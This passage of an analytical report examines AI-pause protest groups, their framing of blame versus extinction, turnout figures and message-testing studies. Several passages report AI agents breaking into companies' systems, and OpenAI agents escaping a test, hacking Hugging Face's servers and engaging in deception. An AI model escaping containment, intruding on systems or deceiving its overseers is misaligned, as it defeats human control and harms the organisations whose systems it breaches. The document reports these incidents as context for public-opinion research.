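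Stop AI blames the government too. It calls the American authorities "tyrannical because they refuse to protect us", although it says it would prefer friendly relations with them. It promises never to turn violent, but one senior member allegedly renounced that promise in November 2025.

Stop the AI Race blames the heads of AI companies for refusing to promise a conditional pause. In July 2026 its supporters marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which could make that promise (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026).

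Its choice of place was less fitting in September, when protesters met outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business software company Salesforce (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The conference attracts a large audience from the technology industry, but Salesforce is not one of the developers whose promise would end the race.

An accusation of recklessness can be stronger when the accused stands to profit. AI researchers and local people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). The timing gave people a reason to think about who was getting rich. The Berlin experiment cannot show how much a profit motive adds to anger, because the bank employee who knew of the risk was also the one who took a bonus.

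### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike to press their demands on specific AI companies. Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the July march, and Denys Sheremet protested outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more powerful models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Stop the AI Race now demands essentially the same promise from every company.

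A hunger strike addresses two of the problems with blaming someone for a risk. Extinction has no victims yet, but a person who has not eaten for a week is visibly suffering, and passersby can ask why. The strike also makes a request that a particular executive can meet. Hassabis could not end the AI race alone, but he could have answered Trazzi in a sentence, which made it harder for him to say that events were beyond his control.

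A hunger strike is also a way to show sincerity. Passers-by who hear that AI may kill everyone can reasonably wonder whether the speaker believes it. They have less reason to doubt someone who is refusing food over it, though a sincere person can still be wrong.

One objection to a hunger strike is that the striker, not the company, causes the hunger. An executive who gives in might also encourage the next person with a demand to stop eating. Onlookers will probably blame the company only if they already think the demand is fair. Someone who thinks it fair to ask Google DeepMind for a conditional promise may be angry that it would not make one. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will more likely feel sorry for the striker or find the strike manipulative. None of the three strikers got what they asked for before they began eating again.

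### The people against Big Tech

Irreplaceable's web page for its protest on 20 October 2026, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, calls for "the people", not "big tech CEOs", to determine the future of AI. The group's main demand contains no argument about whether a company can control its machines. Of these campaigns, Irreplaceable's comes closest to what Gamson calls an injustice frame.

Some protesters object that nobody chose the people in charge of AI. People can share this objection whatever they think AI will do, so it can unite those with different worries. KQED saw signs outside OpenAI's San Francisco office reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In Boston, students planned to walk out of class to demand a national freeze on AI development and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling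 for freeze on AI development* (2026). WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as the speakers' expected topics.

Irreplaceable's website prominently features extinction, which is not on that list. Under its demand, the group displays seven quotations, two from American senators and five from current or former employees of OpenAI or Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's safety methods, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic, accuses them of "gambling with our lives".

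Irreplaceable combines the two leaflets. It makes the accusation itself and leaves the warning to people from the industry, which makes the warning harder to dismiss. Because it blames chief executives and not everyone who works for them, it can also use employees as witnesses.

The method works less well with the executives. One of the seven quotations is from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says that companies must slow down, and another is from Altman. Both are among the "big tech CEOs" the people are supposed to take control from. Some readers will take the quotations as proof of recklessness. Others may think that Amodei is already on the protesters' side.

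The organisations behind the walkout brought members with them. Irreplaceable lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change. The list also includes Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger founded to organise the public against large-scale risks from AI. Most of the others existed before chatbots became a political issue. A unionised nurse already has a group to be angry on behalf of, so Irreplaceable does not have to persuade her to see herself as an activist against extinction.

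Pull the Plug makes a similar accusation in Britain, but it concentrates on harms that have already happened. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, an invitation to its march on 5 December 2026, the group objects to "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". It complains of the "theft of copyright" to train language models, misinformation, invasions of privacy and damage to the environment, and says that women, racialised people and trans people suffer more than most. The text does not mention extinction. Marchers could sign up for a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

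These complaints concern people who have already been harmed. An illustrator whose pictures a company used without permission can say who did it, when, and what harm it did. But a company could pay the illustrator and protect people's privacy and still build the systems that PauseAI fears.

Pull the Plug organised the December march with Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protest. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) described the march going from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Campaigners also objected to the energy that data centres use. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report for Indian readers, also mentions the heads and says marchers were worried about job losses and growing inequality.

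Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop AI, but they are an odd choice if the main worry is extinction. The pause groups usually march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders most passers-by would not recognise. Almost everyone knows the faces of Musk and Zuckerberg, who are two of the richest people in the world. They make good symbols of unelected power, and a giant head can make people laugh as well as feel angry. They are also the kind of personal target that Gamson thought could distract a movement from institutions.

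### What the extinction-first groups object to

PauseAI and Stop AI put extinction first but also make room for other concerns. Under its principle of "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", PauseAI accepts members who worry about extinction, cyberattacks or democracy, as long as they want AI development paused. Stop AI goes further and demands bans on AI-generated images, mass surveillance and biased decisions about insurance claims.

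Some campaigners who put extinction first worry about other complaints taking over. Organisers of PauseAI in Australia estimate that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. When politicians or journalists bring up data centres, the organisers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction. They see a real danger that the group could become a vehicle for general hostility to AI.

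When Transformer published its guide to the protest groups, commenters from PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI", and the article now carries a note that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI. PauseAI lets its volunteers use AI in their work and says it wants no "purity spirals" about being against AI. A coalition that includes people who want to ban image generators might find this position hard to accept.

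Party politics is another source of tension. PauseAI rules out partisan campaigning because people tend to adopt opinions in bundles, and it does not want concern about AI to become a left-wing or right-wing cause. Several of Irreplaceable's partners are well-known progressive organisations, and neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is listed as a partner. If opposition to "big tech CEOs" becomes a progressive cause, conservatives who fear losing control of AI may stay away. But the progressive partners have members, staff and experience of organising protests, which PauseAI largely lacks.

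The most serious objection is that the anger could win concessions without stopping the race to build more powerful systems. A broad movement might frighten governments into requiring data centres to use less water, taxing the companies and paying artists for their work. Most of the coalition would then have won something, and many of its members might reasonably stop campaigning. People who want a halt also worry that skilled politicians or the companies could take over a movement whose members share an enemy but not a goal. One fear is that companies will set up a body to regulate the industry, use it to block their rivals' research, and exempt their own.

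PauseAI's organisers answer that public concern about AI is growing whether they like it or not, and that somebody will use it. They think the best protection is a demand so precise that supporters would notice if anyone weakened it. Irreplaceable has partly met this condition by asking for a freeze, which is close to what PauseAI wants. A freeze would also suit most of Irreplaceable's partners, at least for a time, because a company that trains no new models needs fewer new data centres.

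Pull the Plug's remedy is harder to reconcile with a pause. Its slogan is about who decides, according to its *Let People Control AI*, and after the December march it planned an assembly to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. If ordinary people heard the arguments and voted to keep developing AI under better rules, Pull the Plug would have much of what it asked for, but PauseAI would not, because it demands safety as well as democratic control.

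PauseAI also has disagreements with people who share its fears, including a break with PauseAI US over condemning those who work at AI companies.

### How many people came

The marches have been small, with the largest reported numbers in London.

| Date in 2026 | Place and organisers | Reported turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | More than 300 | CiudadCCS |
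| March | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Dozens | Campbell |
| July | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 17 September | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | San Francisco, Irreplaceable | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November | London, PauseAI UK | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS, Mills |
| 5 December | London, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | Mills |

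The London figures for November and December are the least certain. CiudadCCS is a newspaper in Caracas, and Mills writes for a small site that covers the AI industry. Both put the November march at about 1,000 people, but they may have taken the number from PauseAI, which called the march its largest rally so far.

The San Francisco rally on 20 October was part of a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses. If each had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200. The real number could be much higher, because San Francisco may not have been typical. Of 22 walkouts that Irreplaceable advertised before giving details, 19 were at universities, where an organiser can reach thousands of students in a morning.

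Even a generous estimate is far below the 3.5 per cent of Americans, or about 12 million people, that Stop AI thinks necessary and hopes to involve in peaceful protest. The group took this threshold from research on movements that tried to overthrow governments, which may be a poor guide to how many people it takes to change technology policy.

About 1,000 people joined PauseAI's march, which warned about extinction, and a few hundred joined Pull the Plug's, which accused Big Tech (see table). The marches were unusually similar. Both took place in London on a Saturday, two weeks apart, and followed the same route from the BBC to Downing Street. Even so, the difference in turnout is not enough to tell which message was more persuasive.

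Nobody knows how many people each message reached. Suppose 100,000 people saw PauseAI's invitation and 1 per cent of them came, while 20,000 people saw Pull the Plug's and 2.5 per cent came. PauseAI would have had 1,000 marchers and Pull the Plug 500, even though Pull the Plug's message was two and a half times as effective. The second march may also have lost people who felt they had done their part at the first.

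News can do far more than wording to attract supporters. In September 2026, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate came soon after reports of AI agents breaking into companies' systems. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The group had been giving much the same warning for three years, and only two people had come to its first protest in 2023. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked.

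The same news prompted a protest at Downing Street that month. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connected the protest to Hubinger's warning. The warning had become more alarming as it spread, since Hubinger was writing about the next ten years, but Foot's article described a danger of extinction "by the end of the decade".

The clearest evidence that something other than the frame affects turnout comes from Stop the AI Race, which drew hundreds of people in July and about two dozen in September, in the same city and under the same name. The September rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work or in class. The October walkout was also on a weekday, a Tuesday, so its small turnout in San Francisco is weak evidence against Irreplaceable's populist message.

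Marchers also bring their own messages. Pull the Plug advertised the December march without mentioning extinction, but one placard there read "Stop AI before it stops us". Attendance figures don't show how many people came because they feared for their lives, because they were angry about copyright, or because a friend was going.

A group with a large mailing list could learn more by sending a warning to a random half of the list and an accusation to the other half, then recording who turned up. PauseAI UK has tens of thousands of new supporters and could do this before its next march.

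## What tests of AI messages have found

Several organisations have tested messages about AI on survey panels and focus groups. In the two tests that compared topics, such as jobs and extinction, extinction came last overall. This may be less bad for the pause groups than it looks, because the topics differ in several ways. A story about a data centre has an owner and some unhappy neighbours, while a story about extinction may have neither. People could respond better to the data centre because they know whom to blame, think they can stop it, or believe it will happen. None of the tests separates the effect of anger at companies from that of fear of a catastrophe.

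### Which harms people would act on

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It had preregistered the trial, recording its plan before collecting data. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38, while human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so 14 is probably not the percentage of readers who would act.

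By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This makes the trial more informative than an opinion poll, but signing a petition is one of the easiest political acts, and people can want regulation without wanting a pause.

The trial varied the harm that messages described but not their emotion. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to compare eight conditions, including messages about job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risks. If it kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, the researchers could have reliably detected a difference in signing rates of about eight percentage points between two harms, but would probably have missed a difference of three or four.

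Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Social Change Lab had some reason to expect this, having already called anger the "most obvious ingredient" of a successful movement in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). But the trial randomised what people read, not how they felt. Someone who already disliked technology companies could have been both angrier and more willing to sign, whatever the message. The result is good evidence that angry people act more on AI, but weaker evidence that making people angry would get them to act.

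People were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now, and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for. News seems to matter too. Participants' written answers showed more anger about child safety in the week when the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, peaked. Users had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real people.

The harm that worries people most will not necessarily get them to act. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, but environmental damage came top of the mobilisation index. The network took the level of concern to mean that warfare was also the most likely cause of protest. The environmental result would make sense if people think of data centres. Like a wind farm planned next to a village, a data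 centre is new and local, a known company owns it, and a council might refuse permission.

Extinction also came last in an American test. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

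Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least with wording. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second-last in most groups, although they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, and messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Donald Trump's voters and the oldest participants.

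Forced choices of this kind are good for ranking messages but bad for finding out whether any of them works. Suppose four messages would persuade 10, 9, 8 and 7 per cent of readers to sign a petition. The fourth would lose every comparison, even though a campaigner might be very pleased with 7 per cent. The test also had no comparison group that read no message, and it measured people's judgements about the messages, not what they did afterwards.

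One poor message can also lower a theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, the theme's average was zero, meaning participants picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

Messages about jobs may have done better in this test than they would in a real campaign. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. That could help explain why job losses scored only 58 in the British trial. People who see unemployment as a personal problem may find a message about it compelling and still not join others in acting on it.

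### Why warnings about extinction did badly

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the poor results. People tend to push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so they struggle to believe that AI could advance as fast as some forecasts suggest. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Earlier research on other subjects supports all three reasons, but the message test cannot show which of them, if any, made participants reject the warnings about AI.

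The film *The Day After* (1983) is hard to reconcile with this account. It showed the effects of a nuclear war, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it affected public opinion and policy. They argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, people can face the idea of mass death when something has made it imaginable, and the difficulty for AI campaigners would be the lack of a precedent.

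In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, happened to be testing messages before and after the details became known. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions.

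The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found the quotations fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced them with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that people stopped seeing talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

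This result is useful to a movement that relies heavily on quoting the heads of AI companies. A listener who doubts the danger may not care that an executive has warned about it, and may suspect the executive of exaggerating.

The evidence is thin, though. The summary does not give the funder or the number of participants. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. In August it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people stupid with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm also tested an optimistic script about AI, which participants found weak, but it was looking for arguments in favour of regulation and may not have written the best case against it.

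The August script also shows how hard it is to tell blame from fear in this research. Participants heard that an OpenAI model had escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception. Of the three versions of the incident discussed earlier, this is closest to the accident, because the model does everything and OpenAI only owns it. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which suggests fear more than anger. But everyone in a session also heard the rest of the script, which accused the leading companies of not taking safety seriously and called for regulation on those grounds.

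Participants in July supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Campaigners who want rules like these may not need to convince anyone that there is a risk of extinction. The six policies did not include a global pause, which is a much larger demand.

Some liberals doubted that regulation would work, because companies might ignore the rules or the government might enforce them badly. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men feared that China would carry on regardless, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. Both groups accepted that there was a problem but doubted the remedy, which in SIMCA's terms is a lack of efficacy rather than of anger or fear.

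Campaigners can also make a future danger more concrete by describing a victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Stories about an identifiable person harmed by AI raised concern more than stories about statistical victims. The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. So a victim does not have to be real to affect readers, although a campaign that invents one has to make that clear.

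Both ranking tests predate the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings that brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues ran theirs in October 2025, and Social Change Lab reported its trial in March 2026. If someone repeated the tests now, extinction might still come last, but the gap could well be smaller.

Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from other harms. Neuroscience News describes a University of Zurich study in which people who read about existential risks remained just as concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation, which already worried them more. Among individual readers, this counts against Luccioni and LaCroix's argument that fear of extinction draws attention away from what AI is already doing. Newspapers and governments have limited time, so they might still neglect one problem for the other.

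### A test of fear and hope

An Oxford master's dissertation varied the emotion in messages about AI catastrophe, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three versions of an article. All three versions said that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. The frightening version covered only the dangers, the hopeful version stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

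The frightening article raised estimates of the risk the most. About 9 per cent of its readers rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and its readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate it as extremely low. The article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. Support for the pause was higher among readers who felt more afraid and lower among those who felt more hopeful.

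All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they had more faith that regulation would work and found the article more credible. People who read the frightening or the hopeful version were also somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks.

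These results suggest that fear helps with what the pause groups specifically want. Anger was the only emotion to predict action in the British trial, which seems to conflict with this, but the trial included a real petition, while the dissertation measured opinions and intentions. In the British climate survey described earlier, fear likewise predicted opinions but not behaviour.

The dissertation was a first attempt, as its author warned. It had too many outcomes and too few clear hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. Most importantly, no version tried to make readers angry, so the results are evidence about warnings but not about accusations.

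### A test that blamed someone

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has come closer to testing the effect of an accusation. The methods supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults. The messages were about bias in AI systems and its effects on black, brown and poor communities, rather than catastrophe.

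In the second experiment, 2,931 people either read one of 12 short messages or went straight to the questions. One message, "Critique of Status Quo", accused companies of irresponsible programming practices and society of putting their profits above the public interest. Another described a better future in which people decide together how companies develop AI. A third combined the two. These three messages and the group that read nothing allow a two-by-two comparison of blame and hope. The comparison is imperfect because the combined message was about twice as long as the others, so its readers had more to think about as well as different content.

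Of the other messages, one said that society as a whole was failing in its responsibility, and another said the same of the government. FrameWorks' design could help a pause group choose whom to blame when it decides whether to march on OpenAI or on Downing Street.

FrameWorks asked participants about policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm. It also asked how confident they were that the government, corporations or "we, as a society" could reduce bias in AI. Confidence in "we, as a society" is close to group efficacy. A message blaming companies could increase support for strict laws while lowering confidence that anyone will pass them, and these questions would reveal both effects. But FrameWorks did not ask how angry or afraid people felt, so even a strong effect of the blaming message would not show that anger caused it.

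The groups were also small, with about 225 people in each, so the researchers could reliably detect a difference between two messages only if it was about a quarter of a standard deviation or larger. A short text about bias will seldom have an effect that large.

A pilot survey of 250 people tested definitions of AI. The two most effective definitions described AI as a process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and they made people less likely to think of it as conscious. These definitions might suit anyone who wants readers to blame companies rather than machines. They are harder to use for an activist worried about extinction, because a process that finds patterns in data does not sound capable of killing everyone.

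These experiments are older than their publication date suggests. The surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, according to the supplement, although it also gives December 2022 as the start of testing. Either way, many participants had probably never used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

The table compares the five main tests.

| Test | Participants | What the researchers varied | Who was to blame | Real action |
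|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Type of harm | Not tested separately | Petition |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Theme and style of message | Not tested separately | None |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 Americans | Fear, hope or both | Not tested | None |
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 Americans | Definitions, values, visions and blame | Companies, government or society | None |
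| Engagious | Liberal and conservative focus groups | Evidence that catastrophe is plausible | A model, and companies in general | None |

### Whether people are angry about AI

A campaign might not need to make people angry if they are angry already. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, surveyed 2,774 British adults and held focus groups. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, an online summary from the report's publisher, says public anger is building. It links this anger to the collapse in support for the governing Labour Party, and says the voters leaving Labour are the "most worried" about AI. But worried voters aren't necessarily angry, and they may have left Labour for reasons other than AI.

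The summary also divides these voters by their trust in the political system. Those who have given up on it tend towards Reform, a right-wing populist party, while those who think someone could still fix it tend towards the Greens. If so, people with similar feelings about AI may choose opposite remedies depending on whether they think existing institutions can work. A pause group that wants an international treaty needs people to have some faith in governments, and anger at the whole system might turn them away from such a group.

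Distrust of the companies is easier to document. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Of these, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. Many participants described technological change as something that happens to them.

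This is a judgement about companies, though, and people can hold it calmly. In the research on collective action, feeling that something was unjust predicted action better than judging it to be unjust. Researchers would learn more from a survey that measured how angry people are about AI, how afraid they are, and whom they are angry at. Without the last measure, they couldn't distinguish someone furious about a chatbot's wrong answer from someone furious at an executive for risking their life.

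At least one AI company has faced an outburst of real anger, from people who wanted more access to AI. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most ChatGPT users. Thousands of people protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available to them again as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag.

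About 13 per cent of the posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27 per cent expressed dependence on it as a friend. Lai suspected that these private losses turned into a public protest because OpenAI had given users no choice. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Lai searched the language of the posts and found that 27.7 per cent of those mentioning a loss of choice also mentioned rights, consent or having a say, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. Posts about a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests that being denied a choice is related to complaints about rights in particular, and not just to being more upset in general.

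Of the posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6 per cent mentioned rights, compared with 14.6 per cent of those that mentioned the removal of a choice in milder terms. The milder posts were no more likely to mention rights than posts with little or no language about choice.

This pattern is weak evidence that the accusing leaflet would work better with "they are forcing this on you" than with "without asking". The figure of 51.6 per cent comes from 16 posts out of 31. All 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could have written many of the 31. People who write "forced" may also be more likely to write about rights, and longer posts have more room for both. Lai treats the pattern as suggestive and makes no claim about cause.

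The comparison with extinction is also loose. These users had already lost something and missed it the same day, so nobody needed to persuade them that the harm was real. Their complaint was about a product, it was obvious who was to blame, and OpenAI could fix the problem by restoring a menu option. Still, the episode shows that people will protest against an AI company for making a decision without consulting them, even when the company thinks the decision improved its product.

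### The missing experiment

To find out whether accusing companies works better than warning about catastrophe, researchers would have to vary the two separately. The simplest way is a two-by-two design, in which researchers randomly give each participant a leaflet that blames someone, mentions a catastrophe, does both, or does neither.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No blame | "More powerful AI systems are on the way. The systems could change how people work and learn." | "More powerful AI systems are on the way. Some AI researchers think the systems could kill everyone." |
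| Blame | "The heads of AI companies are building more powerful systems without asking the public. The systems could change how people work and learn." | "The heads of AI companies are building more powerful systems without asking the public. Some AI researchers think the systems could kill everyone." |

The researchers would add neutral detail to make all four leaflets about the same length. Each leaflet would give the same reason to think that signing a petition for a pause could help, and would end with the same request to sign it. Without that shared reason, the accusing leaflet might discourage readers by making the companies sound unbeatable. If it then failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the anger or the discouragement was responsible.

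After reading, participants would either sign the petition or close the page. The researchers would record which they did and ask how angry they were and at whom, how afraid they were, and whether they thought people could bring about a pause by acting together. Asking people about anger can prompt them to act, so a random half of the participants should get these questions after the petition and the other half before it.

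Suppose 20 per cent of people sign after the leaflet with neither blame nor catastrophe, 24 per cent after the one with blame alone, 22 per cent after the one with catastrophe alone, and 30 per cent after the one with both. Blame then adds 4 percentage points without a catastrophe and 8 points with one. Its average effect, which statisticians call the main effect, is 6 points. The interaction is the difference between 8 and 4, which is 4 points. It would mean people respond more to an accusation when they also think the danger is enormous.

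The interaction between an accusation and a mention of extinction matters for what a group puts in its leaflets. If there is no interaction, each works as well alone as with the other, so a group could leave out extinction without weakening the accusation. If the interaction is negative, mentioning extinction weakens the accusation, perhaps because readers stop believing the leaflet.

Interactions are much harder to detect than main effects. A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, if the effect is about 2.80 times its standard error. That figure is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance.

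With N people divided equally between four groups, and outcomes measured in standard deviations, each group's average has a variance of 4/N. The main effect of blame compares two halves of the sample, so its variance is 4/N and its standard error is 2/√N. The interaction adds and subtracts all four averages, so its variance is 16/N and its standard error is 4/√N. This gives:

```
main effect:  N = (2.80 × 2 / 0.1)² = 3,136
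interaction:  N = (2.80 × 4 / 0.1)² = 12,544
```

The researchers therefore need about 3,100 people to detect a main effect of 0.1 standard deviations and about 12,500 to detect an interaction of the same size. When about a quarter of people sign, 0.1 standard deviations is roughly 4 percentage points, the size of the interaction in the example.

Social Change Lab's trial was large enough to detect a main effect of blame, but not an interaction between blame and catastrophe. The interaction is easier to detect, however, if blame works only when the leaflet mentions a catastrophe. If blame has an effect of 0.2 with catastrophe and zero without it, the main effect is 0.1 and the interaction is 0.2, and 3,136 people are enough to detect either.

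The effect could also be smaller than 0.1. In the earlier worked example based on SIMCA, the likely effect of the accusing leaflet on behaviour was only about 0.08, and the researchers would need 4,900 people to detect a main effect of that size.

The cost is manageable. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 for about 1,600 participants in studies in the United States and Britain. That is roughly $8 a person if 1,600 is the total for both countries, or $4 if it is the number in each. At those rates, 12,544 participants would cost between about $52,000 and $103,000, and 3,136 would cost a quarter of that.

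Like the wildfire experiment, this one would not fully separate the effect of anger from the effect of what people learn. Readers of the accusing leaflets would learn that company heads had not asked the public, and that fact might persuade even someone who felt no anger. If blame increased both anger and signatures, anger would be a plausible explanation for the extra signatures, especially if fear and group efficacy stayed the same.

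Signing a petition is also much easier than joining a march. A pause group with a large mailing list could randomise the same four messages in invitations to a protest and count who came. If 1 per cent normally came, the group would need about 15,500 people on its list to detect a rise to 1.5 per cent from adding blame, and far more to detect an interaction. PauseAI UK may have enough supporters for the simpler comparison. But these people already support the group, many because a warning about extinction frightened them, so a test on them would not show how to recruit strangers.

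## The dispute over condemning people who work at AI companies

Activists disagree about whether to blame AI companies' employees as well as their heads, and about whether to condemn only what the employees do or also call them bad people. Thousands of researchers and engineers build the systems, and many of them could find well-paid work elsewhere. In late summer 2026 this disagreement divided the two organisations called PauseAI.

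### The break between PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI's website used to list PauseAI US among the national organisations in its network, each of which ran its own campaigns. Then PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed volunteers to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US, mainly Holly Elmore. PauseAI added that it still hoped to work with supporters in the United States.

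The rule in the email was "We endorse pointing out harmful actions. But we condemn attacks on people's character." PauseAI said that such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence and that a movement cannot win by vilifying people it wants to negotiate with. PauseAI's 2025 protest over Google's late safety report would comply with the rule.

The email hardly quoted Elmore, so readers argued about what she had done wrong. *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview from mid-2026, contains many examples of her criticism. Liron Shapira asked her about a long list of people she had criticised online. She had called Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who joined Anthropic, a "sellout", and she described another Anthropic employee as egocentric and hubristic. She also criticised a writer who analyses the dangers of new AI models and then uses them.

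The dispute had practical effects because the organisations shared a name. One British supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. After the break, some American volunteers did not know which organisation to work with.

### The case for condemnation

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the most ambitious argument for stigma in a May 2023 essay. Governments may take years to pass a law or agree on a treaty, but people can come to despise an occupation quickly, in many countries at once, without anyone's permission. Miller thought that if the public came to see AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends, partners and the respect of their families. Many would move to other kinds of computing, and investors would avoid AI companies as some already avoid tobacco and weapons companies.

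Miller also thought AI researchers would be especially sensitive to this treatment because they are used to admiration and have other careers open to them, while scientists in some controversial fields have had decades to get used to hostility. In the essay, he predicted a backlash but took no position on whether it would be good. He has since argued that activists should try to provoke one.

Miller's second argument is that activists who say AI may kill everyone but stay on friendly terms with the people building it lose credibility, because they may seem not to believe their own warning. Miller compares them with parents, who would denounce anyone they thought was endangering their children and not just criticise competitive pressures. This resembles Gamson's point that people seldom get angry at impersonal forces, but Miller applies the argument to ordinary employees as well as executives.

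Elmore's reasons are more practical. She argues that there is an emergency, that people easily ignore polite criticism, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She says naming people also brings in recruits and donations. Some of her defenders also hope for a radical flank effect, in which her harshness makes other campaigners look moderate.

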